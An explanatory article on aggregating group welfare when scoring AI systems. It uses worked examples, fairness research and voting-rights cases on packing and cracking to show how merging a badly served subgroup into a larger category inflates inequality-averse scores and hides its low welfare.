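# How merging a worse-off subgroup into a broad stakeholder category hides its low welfare

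## Scoring a system by how well it serves each group

An AI system usually serves many groups of people, and it seldom serves them all equally well. To account for this, researchers measure how much each group benefits from the system and combine the results into a single score, which they can use to compare systems or as a training target. Some scores give extra weight to the groups that fare worst, but a group can get that weight only if its benefit is measured separately. When a small, badly served group is measured together with a larger, better served one, the average can hide how badly the small group is served.

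A *subgroup* here means a set of people whose welfare can be measured separately, such as the speakers of one language. A *category* is the unit the score uses, and it may contain several subgroups. A *partition* divides the population into categories so that everyone falls into exactly one. *Welfare* is the average benefit a group gets from the system (in machine learning, the average reward), on a positive scale that allows comparison between groups.

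### Average within, combine between

A system can serve speakers of different languages unequally. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 14 dialogue games, including word guessing, negotiation and map navigation, in 30 languages. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how often a model finished a game within the rules with how well it played. Mistral-Large-3 scored 54.6 in English and 12.3 in Maltese. Its average over the 30 languages was 40.5, which is a poor guide to how well it serves Maltese speakers. The two commercial models in the test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, performed much more evenly, and neither scored below 70 in any official EU language.

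Scoring how well a system serves each group requires converting its test performance into an estimate of welfare. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) divide a system's performance in each language by the best possible performance on the task or, if that is unknown, by the best achieved in any language. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since two users of equally accurate systems may not benefit equally. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page similarly reports each Claude model's results on a knowledge test in 42 languages as a percentage of the same model's English result. Everything below assumes that scores are comparable enough for 0.3 to mean roughly the same level of welfare in one group as in another.

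Once welfare has been measured, the calculation has two steps. The first averages welfare within each category, and the second combines those averages into one number. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) takes the first step by defining a group's value as the expected utility of a person drawn from it. Any special concern for the badly off enters in the second step, because in the first a person at 0.9 and a person at 0.1 have the same average as two people at 0.5.

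A developer who never writes down a procedure for combining people's preferences still ends up with one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if one reward model (the component that predicts which answers people prefer) learns from everybody's pooled labels, the resulting system optimises an implicit aggregation rule that depends on who did the labelling.

### The weighted power mean

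The usual tool for step two is the weighted power mean. For category averages u₁, …, uₙ and positive weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to 1, it is

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p).

The formula raises each category's welfare to the power p, takes the weighted average, and then reverses the power to return the result to the original scale. It is undefined at p = 0, where its limit, the weighted geometric mean, replaces it. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest welfare of any category. This limit gives the max-min objective, which is to make the worst-off category as well off as possible.

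Take two categories with equal weights, one at 0.9 and one at 0.3.

| p | Rule | Score | Worth of a small gain at 0.3, relative to the same gain at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain average | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 0.52 | 3 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 0.45 | 9 |
| → −∞ | max-min | 0.30 | unlimited |

The last column comes from differentiating the formula. A small gain to category i raises the score in proportion to wᵢuᵢ^(p−1), so with equal weights, a gain to the category at 0.3 counts (0.9/0.3)^(1−p), or 3^(1−p), times as much as the same gain to the category at 0.9. A power mean with p below 1 is inequality-averse in the sense that a gain counts more the worse off its recipient is.

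The choice of p can decide which system wins. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two people, where one option yields benefits of 3 and 0 and the other yields 1 and 1. The sum favours the unequal option and the minimum favours the equal one. In less extreme cases, the winner depends on how low p is. Against a rival system that gives both categories 0.5, the system at 0.9 and 0.3 wins under the plain average and, narrowly, under the geometric mean, but loses at p = −1. The ranking flips at about p = −0.25, and probably no one has a firm moral intuition about that number.

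Philosophers have argued for decades over the two ends of the range, max-min and the plain average. The best-known argument for max-min is John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, recasts it as a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then picks which inhabitant the designer becomes, so the designer's best move is to raise the minimum. Robert Nozick objected that this is far too risk-averse. Max-min also gives no credit for helping anyone but the worst off. Under the plain average, there is no reason to move benefit from the well off to the badly off. Intermediate values of p balance these concerns.

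Someone unsure which p to use can at least compute good policies for a range of values. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) build small portfolios of policies in which, for every p up to 1, at least one policy scores close to the best possible. One test case is a maternal health programme in India, where health workers can phone only some of the enrolled women each week. Two policies were enough to reach about 98% of the best attainable score across the range of p tested.

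### Why this family of formulas

The power mean may look like one arbitrary formula among many, but a short list of conditions singles it out. Cousins proves the result for weighted groups, and Kim and colleagues rely on the same characterisation. In plain words the main conditions are these:

- **Monotonicity:** if one category gains and none loses, the score rises.
- **Symmetry:** only welfare and weight matter, so swapping the names of two categories along with their weights changes nothing.
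- **Independence of scale:** multiplying everyone's welfare by the same factor leaves the ranking of systems as it was.
- **Preference for more equal distributions:** moving benefit from a better-off category to a worse-off one, without overshooting the point of equality, never lowers the score.

Two more technical conditions complete the standard list. The score has to vary continuously with welfare, and categories that two systems serve equally well must have no bearing on which system ranks higher. Everything except the preference for equality already forces the ranking to agree with some power mean. Cousins then adds two conventions about units, so that the score comes out on the same scale as welfare itself. The preference for equality does the remaining work and restricts p to 1 or less. In the example above, shifting 0.1 from the category at 0.9 to the one at 0.3 leaves the plain average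 at 0.60 but lifts the harmonic mean from 0.45 to 0.53. (Max-min belongs to the family only as a limit. Strictly speaking it fails monotonicity, since a gain to anyone above the bottom leaves the minimum where it was.)

This derivation supports the formula only as far as one accepts its conditions, and the scale condition is the most doubtful. Reward models often produce numbers with no natural zero, so adding a constant to everyone's reward seems as harmless as rescaling it. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead require that adding a constant make no difference, which leads to a family of formulas with exponentials in place of powers. Another set of axioms yields the Gini family, which assigns weights by rank, from worst off to best off.

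The conditions don't determine p either. Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, considers stronger conditions that would narrow its range. One guards against extreme harm to a few by requiring the score to fall to zero whenever any category's welfare does, which means p must be 0 or below. But then a single category stuck at zero keeps the whole score at zero, however much everyone else gains, and anyone who finds this intolerable needs p above 0. Both positions seem defensible.

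### Population weights and equal weights

The weights are chosen separately from p. *Population weights* count each category by its share of people, while *equal weights* count every category the same. If the category at 0.9 holds 80% of the people and the one at 0.3 holds 20%, the plain average is 0.78 with population weights and 0.60 with equal weights. At p = −1, the scores are 0.64 and 0.45, respectively.

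Neither equal weights nor population weights are obviously right. Hakimov and colleagues weight all 30 languages equally in their average, so Maltese counts for as much as Chinese. That makes sense if each language community has a claim to decent service, but much less sense if the aim is to count users. Blasi and colleagues allow for both views by weighting each language by its number of speakers raised to a power τ, where τ = 1 gives population weights and τ = 0 gives equal ones. They used this formula to identify which languages most needed work. Under population weights, the priorities were languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Intermediate values of τ gave higher priority to languages with many speakers and poor technology, such as Amharic and Yoruba, while values close to 0 gave priority to very small languages such as Warlpiri and North Sami.

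Weights and curvature also have different uses in practice. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use an objective from the same family to decide whose preferences should get limited human labelling effort when an AI model guesses the rest. A weight gives fixed priority to people who matter especially to the application. A curvature parameter, which corresponds to p, gives priority to whoever is currently worst represented in the training data, and this priority fades as that person's data improve. They also prove that once the curvature parameter is low enough, the best allocation is the max-min one whatever the weights, provided there is only one such allocation. The choice of weights therefore makes little difference near the max-min end.

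Cousins's 2023 axioms include weighted decomposability, which requires that the score stay the same when an evaluator splits a category into parts with equal welfare and divides its weight among them. Population weights divide this way, but equal weights do not, because a category split in two then has twice the weight of any other category. Even with population weights, the score is guaranteed to stay the same only if the parts have equal welfare.

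### Where the categories come from

Both steps, averaging within categories and combining the results, need a partition. The partition appears in the formula only as an input, the list of categories from 1 to n, and none of the axioms bears on how to draw it up. For Kim and colleagues, stakeholders can be the demographic groups of a democracy, the stakeholders in a company, or "abstract differences in values or preferences".

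Their own simulation of disaster relief divides neighbourhoods into 12 clusters, using three levels of household income, two of distance from critical infrastructure and two of population density. Without density, there would be six. For the Indian health programme, they report results by education and also by age, which divide the same women into different groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses HUMAINE, a collection of 174,000 votes in which people compared the answers of two language models. It too groups the voters in two ways, by ethnicity in one analysis and by political affiliation in another.

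Dividing people by language is also a choice, though it looks more natural. Blasi and colleagues found question-answering systems about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya, so a single figure for Swahili averages over people who get different service. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct an example of how much such an average can hide. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, with 80% of the first group and 20% of the second in favour. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall 50% exactly.

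Formal guarantees also depend on which groups are specified. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that their training method protects every group in a collection at once, even when the groups overlap, but someone has to specify the collection beforehand.

A small example is enough to study what the choice does. Suppose a system serves three subgroups. X makes up 50% of the population and has welfare 0.7, Y makes up 40% and has 0.8, and Z makes up the remaining 10% and has only 0.2. If each subgroup is its own category, the scores are:

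| Rule | Population weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (p = 1) | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Max-min | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Z's low welfare is visible throughout this table, slightly in the top left corner and very clearly in the bottom row. Now suppose the evaluator's records combine Z and Y into one category, perhaps because a form offered too few options. The system still treats every person exactly as before. How does combining the groups change the score, and how does it change what a developer who optimises that score will do next?

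## What merging two unequal subgroups does to the objective

Once the records combine Y and Z, the evaluator can compute only one welfare figure for both. Y makes up four-fifths of the new category, with welfare of 0.8, and Z makes up one-fifth, with welfare of 0.2, so the category's average is 0.68. X, the other half of the population, is at 0.70, so the system now appears to serve two equally large categories almost equally well.

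Below, the *fine* objective is the one that scores X, Y and Z separately, and the *merged* objective is the one that scores X against Y and Z together. With population weights, the same system gets these scores:

| Rule | Fine | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (p = 1) | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.651 | 0.690 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.583 | 0.690 |
| p = −5 | 0.316 | 0.690 |
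| Max-min | 0.200 | 0.680 |

Merging the subgroups does not change the plain average, because averaging in two stages with population weights gives the same result as averaging once. Every other score rises, and it rises more the lower p is, even though nobody's welfare has changed.

The merged column also barely changes with p, because hardly any inequality remains between the categories. An evaluator who checks the result by trying several values of p will get similar results, and may take this as a sign that the result is robust when it is only a product of the merge. Merging can also distort comparisons over time. If last year's evaluation used three categories and this year's uses two, a rise from 0.583 to 0.690 looks like progress even if it comes entirely from the merge.

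### Why the score cannot fall

In general, with population weights and p below 1, a merge can never lower the score. The proof uses Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends downwards, as the square root does, its value at the average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points. For instance, the average of 0 and 4 is 2, whose square root is about 1.41, while the square roots of 0 and 4 average only 1. The inequality is reversed for a curve that bends upwards.

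Inside the power mean, X contributes the same amount to the weighted average of powers before and after the merge, so only the contribution of Y and Z can differ:

fine: 0.4 × 0.8ᵖ + 0.1 × 0.2ᵖ

merged: 0.5 × 0.68ᵖ

There are four cases.

- **p between 0 and 1.** The curve uᵖ bends downwards, so the merged contribution is at least as large as the fine one. Reversing the power keeps larger numbers larger, so the merged score is at least as high.
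- **p = 0.** The same argument works with the logarithm, which also bends downwards.
- **p below 0.** Now uᵖ bends upwards, and the merged contribution is the smaller one. At p = −1 it is 0.74, against 1.00 for the fine objective. But reversing a negative power turns a smaller sum into a larger score, so the merged score is again at least as high.
- **Max-min.** A category's average is never below the welfare of its worst-off subgroup, so replacing the subgroups by their average cannot lower the minimum.

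The argument works for any number of subgroups and any positive welfare levels. For finite p below 1, the score stays the same only if the merged subgroups have equal welfare. (Max-min also stays the same when the worst-off subgroup is outside the merged category.)

The fine score equals what the merged objective would give if the evaluator entered Y and Z at their own power mean instead of their plain average. At p = −1 that power mean is 0.50, and two equal halves at 0.70 and 0.50 give 0.583. The merge replaces 0.50 with the plain average, 0.68. The plain average is the power mean at p = 1, and a power mean never falls as p rises, a standard fact that Kim and colleagues use in their search for portfolios. The merge can therefore only raise the value entered for Y and Z.

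Equal welfare is also the case Cousins has in mind when defending unequal weights, since weighting by population share keeps the score constant when a group is split into equally well-off parts. If X is split into two quarters of the population, both at 0.7, each contributes 0.25 × 0.7ᵖ, for the same total of 0.5 × 0.7ᵖ as before. This is a useful safeguard against arbitrary relabelling, because an evaluator who splits X by month of birth will probably get the same score.

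It gives no protection to Z, because Y and Z are not equally well off. Suppose that X also consists of two equal halves, one at 0.9 and one at 0.5. Its average is still 0.7, but scoring the halves separately lowers the fine score at p = −1 from 0.583 to 0.563. Under population weights, finer reporting can only lower a system's score or leave it unchanged, so developers have little incentive to report more finely.

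### How much the merge hides

Merging the subgroups removes a loss of 0.18 from the score, the gap between the merged category's plain average of 0.68 and its power mean of 0.50. Economists call this gap, as a share of the average, the Atkinson index, which here is about 0.26. Cousins shows that the power mean always equals the plain average multiplied by one minus this index, so using a category's plain average amounts to assuming that the index is zero inside it.

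A simple approximation shows what the loss depends on. Let m be the category's average welfare and v the variance of welfare between its subgroups, weighted by size. Expanding uᵖ around m and keeping terms up to the second order gives

average of uᵖ ≈ mᵖ × (1 − p(1 − p)/2 × v/m²).

Reversing the power then gives a power mean of about m − (1 − p)/2 × v/m, so the hidden loss is roughly

(1 − p)/2 × v/m.

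With two subgroups, v equals the product of their shares times the square of the welfare gap between them. For a given average, doubling the gap therefore quadruples the estimated loss. For Y and Z, v is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.0576, and the estimated loss at p = −1 is 0.085.

The true loss is 0.18, more than twice the estimate. The approximation assumes that every subgroup is fairly close to the category average, but Z's welfare is less than a third of that average. If Y were at 0.7 and Z at 0.6, the estimate would be 0.0024 and the true loss 0.0026, which is good enough for most purposes. At very low p the formula overestimates the loss, because the estimate grows without limit while the true loss cannot exceed 0.48, the distance from the average down to Z. The formula is a reasonable guide to which categories deserve a closer look, but it is least accurate for subgroups far below the average,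 which are the ones the evaluator most needs to find.

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) provides another way to measure how much inequality merging hides. It uses a family of measures that split inequality into a part within groups and a part between groups. It computes the between-group part by assuming that everyone in a group receives the group's mean. Merging categories does the same thing to the data. On the variance-based measure in this family, about 99.7% of the inequality among X, Y and Z is within the merged category, leaving 0.3% between the two categories that the evaluator can still compare.

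Speicher and colleagues also tested existing methods for fair machine learning, most of which target only the between-group part of unfairness. The methods reduced that part, but they could increase inequality within groups so much that overall unfairness was worse than under ordinary training.

### Z loses its priority

A flattering score is more than a reporting problem because developers act on it. When they decide which group to improve the system for, they look at how much the score would rise.

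Suppose everyone in Z gains a small amount. It is easiest to work with the weighted sum of powers, before reversing the power, because it ranks systems in the same order as the power mean. Under the fine objective, the value of the gain is proportional to Z's weight times its welfare raised to the power p − 1:

0.1 × 0.2^(p−1).

In the merged category, Z is only a fifth of the people, so the category's average rises by a fifth of the gain. The category's weight is 0.5, and the value of the gain is proportional to

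0.5 × 0.2 × 0.68^(p−1) = 0.1 × 0.68^(p−1).

Z's population weight of 0.1 survives the merge. What changes is the welfare level that sets the priority, which is now the category's 0.68 instead of Z's own 0.2. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor by which Z's priority shrinks:

(category average / Z's welfare)^(1−p).

Here the ratio is 3.4. At p = 0 the priority shrinks by a factor of 3.4, at p = −1 by 3.4² ≈ 11.6, and at p = −5 by more than 1,500. (The slope of the power mean itself falls somewhat less, by a factor of 8.3 at p = −1. The merge also raises a multiplier common to all groups, which has no effect on how gains to different groups compare.)

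At p = −1, a small gain per person has the following value relative to the same gain for a person in X:

| Recipient | Fine objective | Merged objective |
|---|---|---|
| X, at 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Y, at 0.8 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Z, at 0.2 | 12.25 | 1.06 |

Y is the best-off subgroup and had the lowest priority of the three before the merge. Afterward it has slightly higher priority than X, only because the system serves Z so badly.

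Inside a category, the objective is a plain average, however low p is. A unit of benefit counts the same whether it goes to someone at 0.2 or to someone at 0.8. This holds even under max-min. After the merge, the worst-off category is at 0.68, and a developer can lift it to X's level of 0.70 by raising either Z by 0.10 or Y by 0.025. Both options improve the objective equally. If Z speaks a language with little training data, improving the service for Y is probably cheaper, so the developer has a reason to work on the best-off group even though max-min is meant to help the worst off.

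Making the objective more inequality-averse, the natural response to a neglected group, helps between categories but does nothing within them. A rule that sets its own degree of inequality aversion has the same weakness. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes such a rule for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The rule computes a fairness index, which is 1 when all groups get identical rewards. When the index is below 0.9, the rule gives extra weight to groups that have been poorly served in the past. At 0.9 or above, it uses the plain average. *APPA* (2026) takes the same approach with a stricter threshold of 0.99, to prevent over-correction once the groups are level. But the index is calculated only from the groups on the list. With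 categories at 0.70 and 0.68, the looser rule would almost certainly switch to the plain average while Z was still at 0.2.

### A decision that flips

Suppose the developer can replace the current policy with a second one that serves Z much better and Y somewhat worse.

| | Current policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of X | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Welfare of Y | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Welfare of Z | 0.20 | 0.50 |
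| Average of Y and Z together | 0.680 | 0.676 |
| Fine score at p = −1 | 0.583 | 0.680 |
| Merged score at p = −1 | 0.690 | 0.688 |

Under the fine objective, the second policy wins easily at p = −1. It wins at every p below about 0.92, so even very mild inequality aversion is enough to favor it. It loses at every p under the merged objective, because X's welfare is the same under both policies and the other category's average falls from 0.680 to 0.676, which lowers every power mean and the minimum.

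The merged objective favors the current policy because the alternative slightly lowers total benefit. Z, which is 10% of the population, would gain 0.30 per person, adding 0.030 to the overall average. Y, which is 40%, would lose 0.08 per person, subtracting 0.032. An evaluator who uses the plain average would also keep the current policy, and so would have no objection to the merge. But the merge is a problem for an evaluator who chose p = −1 to give the badly off more weight, because it in effect applies p = 1 to any trade-off between Y and Z.

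The two policies' merged scores also differ by only 0.002, while their fine-grained scores differ by nearly 0.1. A developer might well treat the policies as equivalent and choose the one that costs less.

The merged objective can also reward making Z worse off. If a change raises Y from 0.80 to 0.83 and lowers Z from 0.20 to 0.10, the category average rises to 0.684, so the merged score rises at every p. But the fine score at p = −1 drops from 0.583 to 0.455.

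Brodkey and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with real preferences. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and trained policies to choose which coffee to serve, using one simulated comparison per person. They then measured how well each policy served six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age, coffee expertise and working from home. Policies trained on everyone as a single group raised average welfare above what people got from a random coffee, but lowered it for several subgroups.

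The measure of damage was the welfare each group could have had from its own best fixed mix of coffees, divided by the welfare it got, so higher is worse. The worst group's ratio averaged 1.12 with random coffee, 1.25 when the learning method treated everyone as one group, and 1.08 when the same method had the list of groups. Part of the improvement from 1.25 to 1.08 comes from being able to serve different coffees to different groups, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Comparing the one-group policy with random coffee is a cleaner test because both give everyone the same mix, and the one-group policy served its worst group less well than random coffee did.

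### What happens when people train on different groupings

The algebra describes what an objective rewards, but training may not follow it closely. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. They trained 306 models on image and text tasks, varying how they divided the training data into groups. One of their methods, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss of the worst-off group, so it corresponds to max-min.

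The researchers built a misleading pattern into each dataset. In the chest X-rays, for example, a pacemaker usually went with one diagnosis and its absence with the other, so a model could do well in training by detecting pacemakers. Such a model fails on the minority of images that break the pattern. The pattern was also stronger for one sex than for the other, which made the model look less accurate for one of them.

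The choice of groups strongly affected accuracy, measured here as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Groupings that kept the pattern-breaking examples apart from the rest improved accuracy by more than 0.07 in some cases, while other groupings reduced it by as much as 0.08. Dividing the data by sex alone, or by the equivalent attribute in the other datasets, usually gave worse results than no correction, even though accuracy differed between those same groups. The derivation above suggests why. Each sex's category contained a few badly handled images among many well handled ones, so giving more weight to the whole category mostly gave more weight to images that were already handled well.

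Merging the pattern-breaking groups with one another, however, did little harm. Accuracy for the worse-served of the two groups (such as men and women) was about 0.77 with that merge and 0.78 without it, compared with 0.71 for uncorrected training and 0.69 for grouping by sex or its equivalent. This is also expected, because these examples were all badly served, so averaging them hid little.

Finer groups were not always better. When Alloula and colleagues cut groups in half at random, the results barely changed. This fits the point about equally well-off parts, because random halves of a group get the same service on average. But they also found no significant difference when they split some real categories, such as when they separated mentions of Christianity from mentions of religion in general in a set of online comments. A finer partition seems to help only if it separates cases that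 the model handles differently and the training method can act on the difference.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives theoretical support for this. It studies worst-group training when the data contain a subgroup that is missing from the list of groups, and proves that, for at least one subgroup, leaving it off the list means that either worst-group training does no better for it than ordinary training, or the training objective permits a solution that is worse for it. A merged subgroup is in a slightly different position because it still counts towards its category's average. In the running example, Z has a fifth of the weight in the average of a category that already looks fine.

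### Equal weights add a second effect

With equal weights, a merge can lower the score. Equal weights are common. *APPA* and the federated RLHF study both compare methods that count each group once, whatever its size, and Kim and colleagues do the same with their stakeholders. Speicher and colleagues remarked in 2018 that many fairness methods ignored group sizes and that the reason was unclear.

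Under equal weights, merging two subgroups averages their welfare, as before, but also changes the weights, because two units become one. We can separate these effects by first giving each subgroup its post-merge weight while still scoring it on its own welfare, and then averaging their welfare.

At p = −1, the score is 0.391 when each subgroup has a weight of one-third. Merging Y with Z gives X half the weight and splits the other half between Y and Z in proportion to their size, so Y gets 0.4 and Z gets 0.1. Scoring the three subgroups separately with these new weights gives 0.583. Averaging Y and Z then raises the score to 0.690. The change in weights therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the rise.

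Z's influence falls both because the merge averages welfare and because it changes the weights. Before the merge, a small rise in Z's welfare counted 12.25 times as much as the same rise in X's. Averaging divides this by 11.6, as it did under population weights. The change in weights divides it by another 5, because Z's weight relative to X's drops from 1 to one-fifth. After the merge, a small rise in Z's welfare counts about a fifth as much as the same rise in X's.

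If X is merged with Y instead, the weight effect favours Z. The new category has an average of 0.744, and Z, which stays separate, goes from a third of the weight to half. The score at p = −1 falls from 0.391 to 0.315. Before the merge, a rise in Z's welfare counts about 12 times as much as the same rise in X's; afterwards, it counts about 25 times as much. Almost all of this comes from the weights, because X and Y have similar welfare and averaging them adds only 0.0003 to the score. Under population weights, the same merge would have raised the score from 0.583 to 0.585.

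The averaging effect cannot lower the score, but the weight effect can raise or lower it. Under equal weights, a change in the score after a merge is therefore poor evidence of whether the merge has hidden anyone. Max-min is the exception because it has no weights to change. Merging X with Y leaves the max-min score at 0.20, while merging Y with Z raises it to 0.68.

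## Packing and cracking, and which merges hide the most

Merging Y with Z hides nearly all the inequality in the running example, while merging X with Y hides almost none. How much influence a badly served subgroup keeps therefore depends on who shares its category. A similar problem arises in drawing electoral districts, where American election lawyers have names for the two main ways to weaken a group by moving district boundaries. *Cracking* spreads the group over many districts so that it is a small minority in each. *Packing* crowds it into a few districts, which it wins by far more votes than it needs.

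### A town with four seats

The legal term for the result is *vote dilution*. In *Thornburg v. Gingles*, a 1986 decision about elections to North Carolina's legislature, the U.S. Supreme Court said that either tactic can cause it, by dispersing black voters into districts where they are an ineffective minority or concentrating them in districts where they are an excessive majority.

In a separate opinion, Justice O’Connor (1986), in *Thornburg v. Gingles*, illustrated the choices with a town of 1,000 voters and a council of four. Black voters are 30% of the electorate, live in one part of town and tend to vote together. With 250 voters in each district, her three ways of drawing the map look like this:

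| Plan | Black voters in each district | Seats they can expect |
|---|---|---|
| One very safe district | 250, with 50 spread over the other three | 1 |
| Two narrow majorities | 150, 150, 0, 0 | 2, but easily lost |
| Even spread | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 0 without much white support |

Each person votes the same way in every row. In the second plan, the black majority's candidate loses a district 120 to 130 if a fifth of its black voters back the white minority's candidate. In the third plan, the black voters' candidate needs about 30% of the white vote in addition to the black vote.

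*Gingles* set the test for vote dilution under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, the federal law against racial discrimination in voting. A minority group had to be large and compact enough to form a majority in one district and had to vote cohesively. The white majority also had to vote as a bloc that usually defeated the minority's preferred candidates. A court then looked at the wider circumstances. The group did not have to prove that anyone meant to weaken its vote.

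The Court found cracking in *LULAC v. Perry* (2006), a challenge to a Texas congressional map. Latino voters in District 23 were close to unseating their congressman when the legislature cut through the city of Laredo and scattered Latino voters into other districts, according to Texas Standard's *How the Voting Rights Act reshaped Texas’ electoral maps*. The state replaced them with voters from a largely Anglo, Republican area, according to the opinion as quoted in Texas Civil Rights Review's *West Texas District Violates Latino Voting Rights* (2010). The Latino share of the district's adult citizens fell to 46%. Latinos were still just over half of all adults in the district, but they could no longer elect anyone. Texas had also drawn a new Latino district that joined two communities more than 300 miles apart, but the Court refused to accept it as a replacement.

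The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) made Section 2 much narrower. A map now violates it only when the evidence supports a strong inference that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Six Southern states redrew their congressional maps after the ruling, according to WashU's *Callais’ impact on voting rights extends beyond 2026 midterms* (2026).

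### Five regions with the same mix

Cracking carries over to welfare scores almost unchanged. Suppose an evaluator scores the system by region instead of by subgroup. There are five regions of equal size, and in each one X is 50% of the people, Y is 40% and Z is 10%. Every region then averages

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.69.

A power mean of five equal numbers is that number for any p. The score is therefore 0.69 under the plain average, at p = −1 and under max-min, so the system appears to serve everyone equally well. With the subgroups listed separately, the score would be 0.58 at p = −1 and 0.20 under max-min.

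Cracking also prevents the evaluator's choice of p, which sets the degree of inequality aversion, from affecting decisions. If each policy on offer serves a subgroup equally well in every region, the five regional averages are equal, and each policy's score is its plain average whatever the value of p. The policy that raises Z from 0.20 to 0.50 and slightly lowers Y therefore scores 0.688 and loses to the current one at every p.

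Real populations are never spread so evenly, but moderate clustering still reveals only some of Z's low welfare. If Z makes up 30% of one region and 5% of each of the others, with X still half of every region, the first region averages 0.57 and the others 0.72. A reader would notice the weaker region, but the score at p = −1 drops only to 0.684, and the lowest regional average is still nearly three times Z's welfare.

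Each region holds 20% of the population and Z is 10%, so even if all of Z lived in one region, Z would make up only half of it, and the region's average could not fall below 0.45. *Gingles* required a group to be large and compact enough to form a majority in a district for a similar reason. If a group could not control a district under any map, the district lines had not deprived it of a seat.

### Two attributes that both look fair

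An evaluator can miss cracking even after dividing people in more than one way. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A population is half black and half white, and half male and half female, with the two attributes independent. A classifier gives a positive label only to black men and white women.

| Share labelled positive | Men | Women | Both sexes |
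|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A report by race shows that the classifier gives a positive label to 50% of each race, and a report by sex shows the same rate for each sex. Only a breakdown by both race and sex shows that it gives none to black women or white men. If a positive label is a benefit worth 1 and its absence is worth 0, every category in the two reports has an average welfare of 0.5, although half the population has a welfare of 0.

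As in the five-region pattern, each category mixes the favoured and the excluded in the same proportions. The evaluator now has two partitions, by race and by sex, but each cracks the excluded subgroups, so publishing both reports side by side adds nothing. Checking error rates may not help either. If the correct labels are random and unrelated to race and sex, the classifier also has the same error rate for each race and each sex.

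The example is contrived, so it leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces anything like it. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, looked for the pattern in four real datasets, on violent crime in US communities, bar exam results, students' course performance and adults' incomes. They trained some models to equalise false positive rates (how often a model wrongly predicts "yes") across single attributes such as race or age, and others to equalise them across very many subgroups defined by combinations of attributes.

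On three of the four datasets, the single-attribute models were much less fair to subgroups than the others. On the bar exam data the two approaches did about equally well. The single-attribute constraint was not useless elsewhere, since tightening it usually reduced subgroup unfairness too, though by less. On the student data even that relationship disappeared. Nobody had designed these models to hide anything. (The researchers measured fairness on the data they trained on, so the results show what each constraint permits and say little about how the models would treat new people.)

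One measure of unfairness is roughly the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population. A 20-point gap for a tenth of the population counts as 0.02, while a subgroup of 1% can never count for more than 0.01, however large the gap. An evaluation that checks subgroups within each category can therefore still give little weight to a very small one.

### Six groups and an "other"

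Packing changes how much weight each group gets, so it matters when every category counts equally regardless of size. For example, a form might cover ten groups of equal size, listing the six with welfare of 0.8 by name and pooling the four with welfare of 0.3 as "other".

| | Ten groups listed | Four pooled as "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the badly served four | 40% | 14% |
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.73 |
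| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Max-min | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The pooled category's welfare is exactly 0.3, so averaging has hidden nothing. The scores rise because four units of weight have become one. Justice Kagan's dissent in *Callais* describes packing in much the same way, as putting a community large enough to elect two representatives into a single district, where it elects one.

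Pooling also changes the developer's priorities. At p = −1, a small gain to one of the four groups is worth about 7.1 times the same gain to a well-served group before pooling and about 1.8 times after. At p = 0, the ratio falls from 2.7 to two-thirds, so an objective that is supposed to favour the badly off now gives less weight to a gain for them than to the same gain for people who are already at 0.8.

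An evaluator can get a similar result while leaving the badly served groups as they are. Splitting each of the six well-served groups in two raises the score at p = −1 from 0.48 to 0.56, because twelve of the sixteen categories are now at 0.8. Merging the badly served groups as well raises it to 0.71. A list of categories that is detailed where service is good and coarse where it is poor raises the score in this way even if its makers never thought about weights.

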